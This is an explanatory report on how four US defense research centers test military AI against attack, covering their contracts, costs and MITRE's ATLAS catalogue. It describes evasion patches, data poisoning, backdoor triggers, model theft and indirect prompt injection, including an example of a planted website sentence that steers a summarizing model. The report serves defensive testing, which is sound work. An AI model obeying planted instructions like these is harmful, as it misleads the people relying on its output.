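# How MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute, Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins APL test military AI against attack

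## The four research centers and the attacks they study

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how an AI model learns or decides, and of defenses against them. These attacks do not require breaking into a computer. A pattern printed on a truck's roof may hide it from a model that searches aerial photographs, and a few altered files in a training set may teach a model a mistake that its owners never notice. The US Army increasingly uses AI for intelligence and command and control, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), so these failures are now a military problem.

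Four nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the US government study attacks on military AI: MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Within the limits of their contracts, they can test an AI system for a military office that wants an opinion other than the manufacturer's.

### FFRDCs, UARCs and sponsors

Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and MITRE runs six more. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Facts 2024* (2024), a government department or agency sponsors each FFRDC, and a university or other nonprofit organization administers it. The sponsor holds the long-term agreement with the center and approves its work. The Defense Department sponsors ten FFRDCs, including Lincoln. Like the other three organizations, Johns Hopkins APL is neither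 a government laboratory nor an ordinary contractor.

The arrangement is meant to give the government technical advice from people who have nothing to sell. MITRE's *R&D Centers* explains that the law bars FFRDCs from manufacturing products or competing directly with industry. MIT runs Lincoln without profit, on a "no-loss, no-gain basis", but the laboratory still depends on the government for its income.

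APL is a university affiliated research center (UARC). Johns Hopkins APL's *About APL* (2025) defines a UARC as a research organization, associated with a university, that maintains engineering or research skills the Defense Department considers essential. A UARC also has a long-term relationship with the department, a primary sponsor, and a primary contract that limits how it may compete. For someone arranging a test, who sponsors the center matters more than which of the two labels it has.

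Since late 2025, US documents have also called the Defense Department the "Department of War". The text below uses "Defense Department".

### The centers

APL is the oldest of the four. Johns Hopkins University set it up in 1942 for war work and still runs it as a division. It is the largest UARC, with several thousand staff and, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *About*, 13 mission areas. The Navy sponsors it, but it also works for the Air Force, the Missile Defense Agency, NASA and others. Each UARC must maintain core competencies for the Defense Department. APL's include submarine security, combat systems, and the testing of strategic systems, and none mentions AI by name. APL studies attacks on AI in its Intelligent Systems Center. Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient AI* describes how researchers there develop ways to detect and remove hidden malicious behavior in models and evaluate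 robustness, meaning how well a model performs when its inputs are noisy or hostile.

Lincoln Laboratory grew out of a 1949 Air Force request for MIT's help in defending against Soviet aircraft that could reach the United States with atomic bombs (MIT, 2025). It was founded in 1951, and its engineers prototyped SAGE, the first real-time air defense system. MIT operates the laboratory under a prime contract with the Air Force. According to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*, about 4,500 MIT employees and 475 subcontracted staff worked there in fiscal year 2025, and the Defense Department provided 90 percent of its funding. The laboratory itself reports 94 percent.

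Attacks on AI are a small part of this work. Cybersecurity and information sciences together received 6 percent of Lincoln's program funding in fiscal 2025, according to MIT. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025) lists the Artificial Intelligence Technology and Systems Group as one of five numbered groups in the Cybersecurity and Information Sciences division, alongside a supercomputing center. The group became known for automatic speech and speaker recognition. Its recent interests, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Technology and Systems*, include adversarial AI and AI assurance, which means finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. A group elsewhere in the laboratory, described in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Embedded and AI Systems*, mainly puts AI on sensors and vehicles but also develops tools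 for establishing trust in AI.

MITRE is a nonprofit company founded in 1958, when engineers who had worked on SAGE at Lincoln moved there to continue that work. It now employs several thousand people, and MITRE's *Work With Us* lists its two principal locations as Bedford, Massachusetts, and McLean, Virginia. One of its six FFRDCs, the National Security Engineering Center, serves the Defense Department. The other five have civilian sponsors, including the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A program office, the military office that buys a particular system, therefore needs to know which part of MITRE it is dealing with.

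MITRE's best-known work on attacks against AI is ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks. MITRE also has a laboratory for AI assurance. Mikel Rodriguez, a former managing director at MITRE Labs, writes on his personal site that he built and led the Defense Department's AI Red Team in that job. AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as its attacker.

The SEI, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, is the youngest and smallest of the four, founded in 1984 and with a staff in the hundreds. The Defense Department sponsors it. The SEI came to AI from ordinary software security, where its CERT Coordination Center has been a central point for identifying and correcting flaws in computer systems since 1988. Carnegie Mellon announced an AI counterpart in November 2023 in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team takes reports of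 attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and its subjects include defense.

### The main attacks

In March 2025, NIST, the US agency for technical standards and measurement, issued a revised vocabulary for these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which labels or estimates (for example, identifying an object as a tank), from generative AI, which produces text or images. The attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or make it leak information. With generative AI, the attacker may also want the system to do something its makers forbid.

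NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance, so a program office has to write into the contract any part that should bind the tester. The taxonomy also leaves out conventional hacking of the computers on which a model runs, so a tester who covers every attack in it has not done an ordinary security test.

The real cases of evasion and poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues collect involve civilian systems: spam filters, malware scanners, a chatbot, and face recognition for unemployment claims. The military examples that follow are illustrations and are not based on known incidents.

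An evasion attack changes what a model sees, at the time of use, so that it decides wrongly. In the classic version the attacker starts from an ordinary image x and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model f give the answer t that the attacker wants:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖₂ measures the size of the change, which can be too small for a person to see. An attacker in the field cannot edit the camera's pixels, however, and has to alter the scene with a pattern that still works at different distances and angles and in different light. Such a pattern, when printed, is called an adversarial patch. On a Lincoln Laboratory flight over Joint Base Cape Cod, an IBM processor running AI picked out test vehicles on the ground from airborne sensor images. An enemy would want a panel or tarpaulin that made such a model miss a real vehicle.

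Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. If a base's intrusion detector regularly retrains on recent network traffic, an enemy with access to the network could send small amounts of traffic resembling a planned attack until the detector learned to treat it as normal. Researchers have described a similar attack on detectors that guard industrial plants, and Lincoln's AI group features a 2023 paper on poisoning models that classify network traffic.

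Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, Vassilev and colleagues note. Targeted poisoning is harder to catch because it changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs. A contaminated baseline may also mislead testers. *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a set of comments by Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues at Lincoln, compares the problem to anomaly detection in cybersecurity, where the record of "normal" behavior may already include an intruder's activity. A model that its makers have unknowingly trained on poisoned data can produce reassuring results in evaluation.

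A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior in a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published method, from 2017, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The model learns to connect the mark with that class, so it mislabels any image that carries the mark. Other researchers have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a military case, a contractor might build a vehicle recognizer on a model from an outside supplier. If a saboteur at the supplier had hidden a backdoor well, the recognizer would perform normally in acceptance tests but label any vehicle with a certain decal as civilian.

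The saboteur in this example must tamper with the training and also get someone to put the decal on the vehicle, so a backdoor is harder to arrange than an evasion attack. A backdoor is also harder to find, because the tester does not know what the trigger looks like.

Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, is the recovery of information about a model's design or parameters. The attacker typically sends the model many inputs and uses the outputs to build an imitation. This method cannot produce an exact copy, but an imitation that performs about as well may be enough. An attacker who has the hardware can use other methods; for example, researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals a device gives off. An enemy who picked up a crashed drone could try to copy its recognition model and then test camouflage on the copy until something worked, without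 alerting the drone's owners. Testers should therefore treat theft as a step toward evasion as well as a loss of secrets.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompting, in which the person using the model types the attack, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is hidden in material the model consults. An enemy with no account on a military network would more naturally use the indirect form. For example, if intelligence staff used a language model to summarize foreign websites, an enemy could add a sentence to one of the sites telling the model to leave a particular unit out of its summary. The attack could do more damage if the model can also search private files or operate other software.

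### White-box and black-box testing

A test result means little without knowing what the testers knew about the model. In a white-box test, they have full knowledge of it, including its training data, architecture, settings and, in NIST's definition, any defenses. In a black-box test, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box tests cover everything in between, such as when testers know the architecture but not the parameters.

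Few real enemies will have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to measure the worst case. They have good reason to, because black-box attackers need little access. Recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker may need no queries at all, because an attack that works on one model often works on another. The attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the result against the real target. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than it seems to, and a system that passes only a black-box test may have faced a weak attacker.

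Florian Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defenses by tailoring attacks to them, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. A test that used only standard attacks from a library, without adapting them, would probably have passed several of the 13.

A sensible test plan includes simple attacks as well as mathematically optimized ones. In one study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 in which someone had deliberately disguised the page. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. A tester who has full access to the model and concentrates on optimized attacks could miss these simpler ones entirely.

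Even a thorough test can only find weaknesses, not prove that there are none. Widely used machine learning methods have no general proof of security like those for some forms of encryption. Researchers can give guarantees only for narrow cases, such as changes to the input below a fixed size.

### What "testing" can mean

The centers use the word "testing" for quite different kinds of work, so a buyer who does not ask which kind a center offers may get the wrong one.

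Researchers who study attacks test whether a type of attack works at all, usually on public models and data, and publish their results in papers. Testers of a fielded system check whether that system, with its own camera, software and operators, fails under an attack that an enemy could actually carry out. Their findings go to the program office and seldom any further. Toolmakers build the catalogues, datasets and software that other testers use. A paper on a patch that fools a public model is little help in predicting how a given drone will behave, and a test of one drone may be out of date once the contractor retrains its model.

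APL's public record is mostly research, along with the datasets, benchmarks and evaluation tools it regularly releases. The laboratory also describes evaluating new AI technologies as a core mission of its Intelligent Systems Center, but it gives no results with that description.

MITRE's record consists mostly of tools for others to use, and ATLAS is the main example. Rodriguez's account suggests that MITRE staff have also attacked Defense Department systems directly, but it is only a line on a personal site and thin evidence of what they tested or found.

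Kratkiewicz and colleagues write that Lincoln Laboratory develops "techniques, tools, and metrics" for assessing robustness, and a staff member quoted in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Staff Build Robust Algorithms to Strengthen Machine Learning Methods* (2020) says the ultimate goal is a set of robustness tools and best practices for others in national security. Only an outline of the laboratory's tests of particular systems is public. The agenda of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *7th RAAINS Workshop* (2026), a meeting on AI for national security, lists a session called "AI Red Teaming". Lincoln staff gave two of its three talks. One was a "mission-driven case study" of AI test and evaluation, and the other covered security assessments of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The organizers held the session at the level of sensitive compartmented information, a category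 of intelligence open only to people with special clearance, and only the talks' titles are public.

The SEI is closest to the toolmakers because it provides a service that testers can use, though it fits none of the three descriptions exactly. The public record of its AI team mostly concerns flaws that other people have found and reported.

For all four centers, the public record has the least information on tests of fielded systems. A program office that wants to judge how well a center does this testing will usually need to ask the center for past reports and have the clearances to read them. Otherwise, it has to rely on the published research.

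## Putting a center to work: sponsors, contracts and limits

To use an FFRDC, a program office asks the center's sponsor to approve a new task under the government's existing contract with the organization that runs the center. For example, an Army office buying a drone might want someone other than the manufacturer to attack the onboard model that detects vehicles in camera images. If it takes this work to an FFRDC, the Defense Department calls the Army office the "work sponsor" and the center's own sponsor the "primary sponsor".

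### What the rules require of an FFRDC

The basic rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. They were in section 35.017 until the government rewrote the regulation in 2025, and they are now in sections 35.401 to 35.409. Older contracts and guidance still cite 35.017, and *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, matches the old numbers to the new ones. Until formal rulemaking, agencies apply the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, as an authorized deviation from the old regulation. The contracting officer should confirm which version governs a given contract.

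An FFRDC must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, have no organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.77* (2018), which applies the regulation to the military's ten FFRDCs, defines an organizational conflict as any past, present or planned interest that may make an organization's advice less impartial or give it an unfair competitive advantage. A center that helped design the drone's detector, or that hopes to design the next version, could have such a conflict.

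In exchange, the center gets access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not see. It may not use that access to compete with industry, and it may not bid for federal contracts, except the contract to run an FFRDC.

As an exception to the ban on competing, the Department of Defense instruction allows laboratory FFRDCs, including Lincoln and the SEI, to respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. The exception does not cover MITRE's defense center, the National Security Engineering Center (NSEC), which is a systems engineering FFRDC. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Director's Message* describes the ban without mentioning the exception.

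Full disclosure also applies only to the center, so a university that runs an FFRDC does not have to disclose its other activities, which may include work with companies. The department can still end the FFRDC if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose. The Army office should therefore ask whether the drone's manufacturer funds research elsewhere at MIT or Carnegie Mellon.

The organization that runs the center must also screen individuals who can influence findings, normally through yearly statements of any financial interest above $15,000 in a single company. Under the defense supplement to the FAR (*235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*), the department may not fund an FFRDC if one of its directors also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the center has an approved conflict-of-interest policy. The section on independence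 covers how well these rules work in practice.

A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the work, and whether the center has kept its objectivity and controlled its costs. *Defense Research Centers*, a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sponsors considered alternatives in these reviews, though some relied heavily on input from the centers' own customers. The SEI's sponsor surveyed 91 offices that used the center, and they concluded that there was no feasible alternative. Lincoln's sponsor used a stronger check, a panel of independent technical experts.

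### From request to report

A task must first fit the center's core competencies, the areas of expertise written into its agreement. AI does not appear on any of the published lists. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's list has sensors, information extraction, communications, integrated sensing, decision support and advanced electronics. The SEI's list, as GAO recorded it in 2022, includes cybersecurity and software assurance, and NSEC's covers systems engineering for surveillance, reconnaissance and weapons. An attack on a drone's vehicle detector could plausibly fit any of the three, but whoever writes the request has to explain how.

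The office must also justify using an FFRDC instead of another source. It can argue that the tester needs the manufacturer's proprietary model and classified information about enemy camouflage, and should have no competing product to sell. The argument that AI testing is specialized is weaker, because private firms sell AI red teaming too.

Next, the office writes a project description with the requirements, method, schedule and deliverables. While drafting, it may consult the center's staff and discuss the job with several FFRDCs to find the best fit, but it may not share one center's written material with another without written consent. For an attack test, the description should also state which attacks the testers will try, how much they will know about the model, and how they will report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended failure. The instruction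 does not require these details, so the office has to add them.

The primary sponsor must then approve the task before it goes on contract. For NSEC, Lincoln and the SEI, that sponsor is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Air Force signs and manages Lincoln's contract but is not the sponsor. The instruction sets no deadline for a decision. Sponsors rank requests by mission and departmental priorities, so a sound proposal can lose to a more urgent one.

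Congress limits how much labor the Defense Department may buy from its FFRDCs each year, so a sponsor with money may still be unable to get work done at one. The limit is measured in staff-years of technical effort, nominally 1,810 paid hours each. Congress set it at 6,053 staff-years for fiscal 2021. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* gives the same figure as the current ceiling and notes that requests usually far exceed it. Study and analysis centers, such as those at RAND, get 1,148 staff-years, which leaves 4,905 for the other five FFRDCs, including the three considered here.

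Staff-years the office has not fully funded on contract expire at the end of the fiscal year. Congress typically also sets separate limits for work funded by the military and national intelligence programs, and the department cannot use ordinary defense staff-years for that work. An office whose drone belongs to an intelligence program should find out early which limit applies.

Contract schedules can add to the wait. According to GAO, in 2022 Lincoln and the SEI took on projects through task orders issued once a year. MITRE had one contract for the Air Force and another, managed by the Army, for everyone else. The Army contract used 15-month orders, and the Air Force contract used options exercised at the start of each fiscal year. An office that misses the annual round could lose months before testing starts. Procedures may have changed since then. Collins reports in *Strategic Services’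 branch receives contracting unit award for 2025* that the Air Force contracting branch made "transformative changes" to MITRE's contract.

The office must also help the center get the data it needs and leave time in the schedule for access requests. The instruction grants an FFRDC special access only where practicable and lawful, and the government might not have what the testers want. If the Army bought a working detector without rights to its parameters or training data, the manufacturer may refuse to supply them, and the center may have to run a black-box test. The office can prevent this by securing those rights when it negotiates the drone contract.

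Results go to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research archive, except for Top Secret documents and certain material on cryptography and communications intelligence. Reports classified Secret still go to the archive, so an office that does not want a list of its drone's weaknesses to circulate should settle the classification and distribution limits before the work begins.

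The sponsoring agreement and the contract, not the instruction, cover intellectual property and data rights in the results. The agreement also covers review before publication. The office should read both documents to learn whether it may give the testers' attack code and patch designs to the manufacturer, which will need them to fix the model. The government still decides whether to accept the drone, because FFRDC staff may not perform inherently governmental work.

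The current public version of the instruction dates from December 2019. GAO, which had recommended that sponsors report on their centers' performance every year, reported that the department planned to issue a revision in fiscal 2025. An office starting a task now should check for a newer version.

### How the rules for APL differ

APL works under the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010), which is older and looser than the FFRDC instruction. The steps are similar. The program office defines a task within APL's core competencies and explains to the Navy why APL should do it. Neither the Navy nor the contracting office may reject work from another part of the department "without sufficient cause", which gives an Army office some protection. But APL must keep outside tasks from disrupting the Navy's work.

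The congressional ceiling on staff-years applies to FFRDCs but not to UARCs such as APL, though the plan allows the department to set its own limits. For an office with money but no staff-year allocation, this exemption may be APL's main practical advantage.

APL also has more freedom to compete. A UARC may bid for science and technology work unless its contracts forbid it, but it generally may not bid against industry for development or production work that draws on expertise the department paid it to build. The plan requires a UARC to have a conflict-of-interest policy and work in the public interest, but doesn't require it to disclose all its affairs to the sponsor, as an FFRDC must. Before choosing APL, the Army office should ask whether the laboratory has bid on research related to the drone or plans to. The plan also doesn't mention sending results to the department's archive, so the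 contract has to specify who receives the report.

### What a million dollars buys

Published contract values are of little help in pricing one test because they are ceilings on all of a center's work over several years. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* gives $12.21 billion for Lincoln through March 2030, while GovContractFinder's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2025) lists the same award at $26.3 billion. The larger figure probably includes a second period, since MIT News reports that the contract runs for five years with an option for five more. Collins puts the Lincoln and SEI renewals at about $30 billion together over ten years, which would leave somewhat less than $4 billion for the SEI. MITRE's Air Force contract has a ceiling of $5.28 billion through September 2028, according to GovCon Wire's *MITRE Secures $101M Air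 Force Contract Modification for NSEC Support*. GAO valued MITRE's Army contract at about $6.6 billion over the same period.

Dividing the defense money committed to each center by the staff-years it supplied gives a better estimate. The table shows the results for fiscal 2021, using GAO's figures. GAO's report covers only FFRDCs, so it has no comparable figures for APL.

| Fiscal 2021 | MITRE (NSEC) | SEI | Lincoln Laboratory |
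|---|---|---|---|
| Defense money committed | $777.4 million | $83.7 million | $726.5 million |
| Staff-years | 2,042 | 203 | 1,134 |
| Cost per staff-year | about $381,000 | about $412,000 | about $641,000 |
| Staff-years for $1 million | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Average defense project | about $2.5 million | about $0.4 million | about $1.1 million |

At 2021 prices, a million dollars would fund a team of four for about eight months at MITRE, seven at the SEI, or just under five at Lincoln. If costs have since risen by a fifth, the same budget buys about 2.2 staff-years at MITRE, 2.0 at the SEI and 1.3 at Lincoln. The cost per staff-year includes everything charged to the contracts, not just pay, and Lincoln's is higher, probably because the laboratory builds and flies hardware. An office that needs only software testing should ask Lincoln for a specific estimate. To update these figures, an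 analyst could start with the spending data for fiscal 2025 in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026) and match it with the staff-year counts that the department reports to Congress.

A million dollars should pay for a careful attack on the model itself, using several methods, some adapted to its defenses. It might also pay for a small trial with printed patterns and real vehicles. Repeated flights at different heights, in different seasons and after each retraining would probably cost much more. The centers' contracts reimburse costs rather than setting a fixed price, so if the work takes longer than planned, the office must find more money or accept a smaller test.

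### Choosing a center for the drone's detector

Lincoln is the strongest candidate if the test must include real sensors and aircraft. Sensors are one of its core competencies, and it has already flown an AI vehicle detector over Cape Cod. A million-dollar project is also about average there. But a million dollars buys less labor at Lincoln than at the other two, and its annual task orders leave little room for late requests.

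MITRE is the simplest center for an Army office to use, because the Army manages one of its two contracts. The job also fits the department's definition of a systems engineering center, which includes testing performance and evaluating the work of for-profit companies. Labor is cheapest at MITRE, and its staff can use the ATLAS catalogue as a starting point for choosing attacks. However, a million-dollar test would be less than half the size of MITRE's average defense project, so it may be hard to get the attention of senior staff.

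The SEI suits an office concerned with the software around the model, or with how to respond once someone finds a flaw. Its published competencies do not include cameras or aircraft. It is also small, and this test would take about 1 percent of the defense staff-years it supplied in 2021.

APL is attractive for its research on robustness and hidden behavior in models, and it is not subject to the staff-year ceiling. An Army office should expect Navy priorities to come first and get a quotation rather than assume APL costs the same as the other three.

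All three FFRDCs have the same legal claim to the manufacturer's data, and a UARC may receive similar access. In practice, the centers differ in which staff hold the right clearances and which buildings can hold the data. The office has to ask about both, because public documents do not list them. For a first, million-dollar test of the model, MITRE or APL looks like the better value. Lincoln is worth the higher price when the office needs to know whether an attack works from the air.

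### The 2026 dispute over overlap with industry

Some people in Washington doubt that these centers should do such work. The regulation already requires the government to show that other sources cannot meet a need as effectively. GAO reviewed ten documents that justified awarding FFRDC contracts without competition, and six acknowledged that other sources could meet some of the requirements. The justification rests on a center's whole range of skills, but a program office buys one task, which a private firm might do well.

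The Ronald Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card* (2026), an annual assessment of U.S. defense innovation, recommended aligning government laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs with "uniquely governmental gaps". Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* describes the proposal as an audit, led by the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, to find work that duplicates or competes with commercial products. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the report card, nonetheless told the outlet, "You always need independent experts. You always need tests and evaluation."

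On that reading, the audit would most threaten the centers' general-purpose attack software and research on public models, which are the easiest to buy elsewhere. A classified test of a particular drone is much harder to replace, especially if the tester must see a competitor's proprietary model. *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, makes a similar distinction. It pushes the Department of War to adopt commercial products faster but calls for continued investment in defense-specific technology that has no large market.

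Hegseth also commissioned a 90-day review of the department's research organizations in January, and the resulting Defense Research Enterprise Review came out in June. According to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*, the reviewers collected more than 200 data submissions and visited 30 sites, including 30 percent of the FFRDCs (three) and 33 percent of the UARCs (five). The evidence did not support closing or merging institutions, and the reviewers recommended changing how the department funds, measures and governs them.

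Both sides have an interest in the answer. The report card's advisory board includes executives of Palantir, Anduril, Boeing and the drone maker AeroVironment, whose companies could gain if work moved to industry, although it also has members from MIT and a university association. An independent panel contributed to the review that found against closures, but the review came from the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which has a stake in the centers as the primary sponsor of NSEC, Lincoln and the SEI.

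The review's best-known number, a staff loss of about 14 percent, refers to the department's own laboratories, not the four centers. A hiring freeze and a resignation program cut the laboratories' workforce. The loss matters to the Army office mainly because it makes testing the drone inside the government a weaker alternative. Those laboratories also have aging buildings, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026) reports that some may lack the stable electricity that AI work needs.

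One of the review's 14 recommendations, a searchable list of specialized test facilities across the department's research organizations, would help program offices directly. Bennet (2026) reported in *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* that the department was still writing its implementation plan when the review came out. Until the department publishes such a list, an office comparing centers has to ask each one what it can test and where.

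## Choosing which attacks to test: MITRE's assurance lab and the ATLAS catalogue

A program office can't fund tests of every attack, so the project description it sends to a center has to pick out the few worth testing. Of the four centers, MITRE has published the most to help with that choice. It runs a laboratory where agencies can work out what might go wrong with an AI system, and it maintains the ATLAS catalogue. Researchers at the SEI have written that testers should start from a particular enemy and ask what that enemy would do.

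### MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE opened the lab in McLean, Virginia, on March 25, 2024. According to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*, it can support work on a system at any stage, from an idea to a fielded product. In an overview of the lab, MITRE (2024) sorts the risks of AI into seven groups: safety, reliability, robustness, interpretability, privacy, equity and security, which means protection against tampering, theft and circumvention. An office that asks for "assurance" without mentioning attackers could therefore receive a sound study that covers only the other risks.

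The lab offers three services:

- **Discovery** is for an office that has a use and a technology in mind. Staff explore the risks and benefits and start an assurance plan with milestones.
- **Evaluation** estimates how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. Staff may run the system in a sandbox at MITRE, test it on internal or synthetic data, or watch people use it.
- **Management** turns the results into fixes, monitoring requirements and advice on governance. It also plans for model drift, the loss of accuracy that sets in as conditions change.

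The lab's evaluation service is the closest to an actual attack test, but an office that doesn't yet know which attacks matter should start with discovery. Under the lab's risk discovery protocol, staff compare the planned application with similar ones to decide which risks deserve attention first. The protocol depends on good comparisons, and MITRE has not published the ones it has, so an office buying a drone should ask which earlier cases staff would use.

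Two instrumented rooms let researchers simulate a mission and observe people working with an AI system, while a web-based tool records measurements. The rooms are also useful for attack tests, because a decoy that fools a drone's detector does little harm if the operator quickly dismisses it, and only a test with operators can measure whether that happens. For language models, the lab has a separate sandbox called SIREN (Secure Integrated Research Environment), where staff can safely build and examine prototypes.

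The lab can also use MITRE's computing clusters, including the Federal AI Sandbox, which has 248 H100 processors. That is enough to train foundation models for the government and far more than an attack on one vehicle detector needs. The lab's guide to AI red teaming is more useful to a buyer, as is a language-model tool that helps acquisition staff analyze companies' answers to requests for information. MITRE's *AI Assurance* also lists Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI models, among the lab's tools.

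### The lab's published cases

MITRE's overview describes three completed cases, all civilian.

A company had built AI into a microscope that displays its findings over the pathologist's view. MITRE's team wrote software that altered the images as real use might, changing the focus and lighting and adding colored distortion or a dark halo from the lens. The altered images made it harder to identify potentially cancerous cells. MITRE gave the company a report on the risks and possible fixes and suggested more work before any clinical use.

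The microscope was not under attack, but the same method applies to a drone's camera, which also has to cope with haze, bad light and poor focus. Unless testers know how often a detector misses trucks on a hazy day, they cannot tell how many more it misses because of a printed pattern.

MITRE's review of systems that check driver's licenses and passports comes closer to covering an attack. The team found that the systems captured documents and faces inconsistently, matched faces better for some demographic groups than for others and gave little explanation of their decisions. Staff might also ignore the systems or trust them too much, and forged data could fool the document readers. For high-security uses, MITRE suggested checking each document against an online database, which would not change the AI model.

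For the hospital robot, MITRE bought a general-purpose machine and installed its own software. The robot finds a patient's room, confirms who the patient is, measures vital signs without contact and returns. The team identified 58 risks and ranked them. The top two, neither of which requires an attacker, were mistaking one patient for another and getting lost. To address them, the team added identity checks, such as wristbands and dates of birth, and more navigation software. Because MITRE had partly built the system it was assessing, the case doesn't show how the lab would handle a manufacturer that disputes its findings.

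The overview gives no error rates or attack success rates for any of the three, and it leaves out the other 56 risks. A buyer can learn from the overview what kind of work the lab does, but not how well the lab does it.

The lab's current web page lists defense among the fields the lab serves but describes no defense case. MITRE staff may have tested military systems there, but MITRE has not published which ones, how, or with what result. The public record of MITRE's attack work for the military is mainly Rodriguez's line about the Defense Department's AI Red Team and a dataset of images containing adversarial patches, which the next section covers.

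MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration, recommended that the government publish red-teaming reports where appropriate. It also recommended that independent parties attack high-risk AI systems before the executive branch buys them and continue while they are in use. For the military, it proposed that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversee the reporting, in consultation with the Defense Department's chief AI office. MITRE has a stake in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to do the testing. The case for repeated, independent tests is still strong, since models change after purchase.

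### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, MITRE, Microsoft and others started it in 2020 under another name and relaunched it in 2021. They borrowed the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks.

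The catalogue has four kinds of entry. The explainer *MITRE ATLAS* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action and a technique as the way the attacker carries it out. For instance, one technique under the tactic "Discovery" is to find out which family of models the target uses. A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. A case study describes a single attack, technique by technique.

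The 16 tactics run roughly in the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving toward an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. The two found only in ATLAS are "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging". The first covers how the attacker reaches the model, from sending it queries to having its parameters. The second covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or building a backdoor.

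One case study describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team on an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

The attackers in that case were Microsoft's own staff. ATLAS includes demonstrations by red teams alongside attacks by criminals and other real adversaries, so a case study does not prove that any enemy has used a technique. Since September 2025, each technique has carried a label for its maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique works, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker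 has used it.

ATLAS has grown quickly. The table combines counts from MITRE's 2021 release notes, the 2025 *Updates* and CyberDefenders. The last mitigation figure comes from EC-Council, another training organization.

| | October 2021 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | about 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | about 69 |
| Case studies | 15 | 33 | 57 |
| Mitigations | not given | 26 | 35 |

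Published totals can differ because some writers count sub-techniques as techniques, which gives 170 for the latest release. The catalogue's growth also reflects the effort MITRE and its partners put into writing entries, so it is a poor measure of how fast the danger is rising.

Much of the recent work on ATLAS has focused on AI agents, which take actions for a user, such as sending email or running programs. MITRE added agent techniques in September 2025 with the security company Zenity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry members contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also wrote playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. MITRE now updates the catalogue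 monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity.

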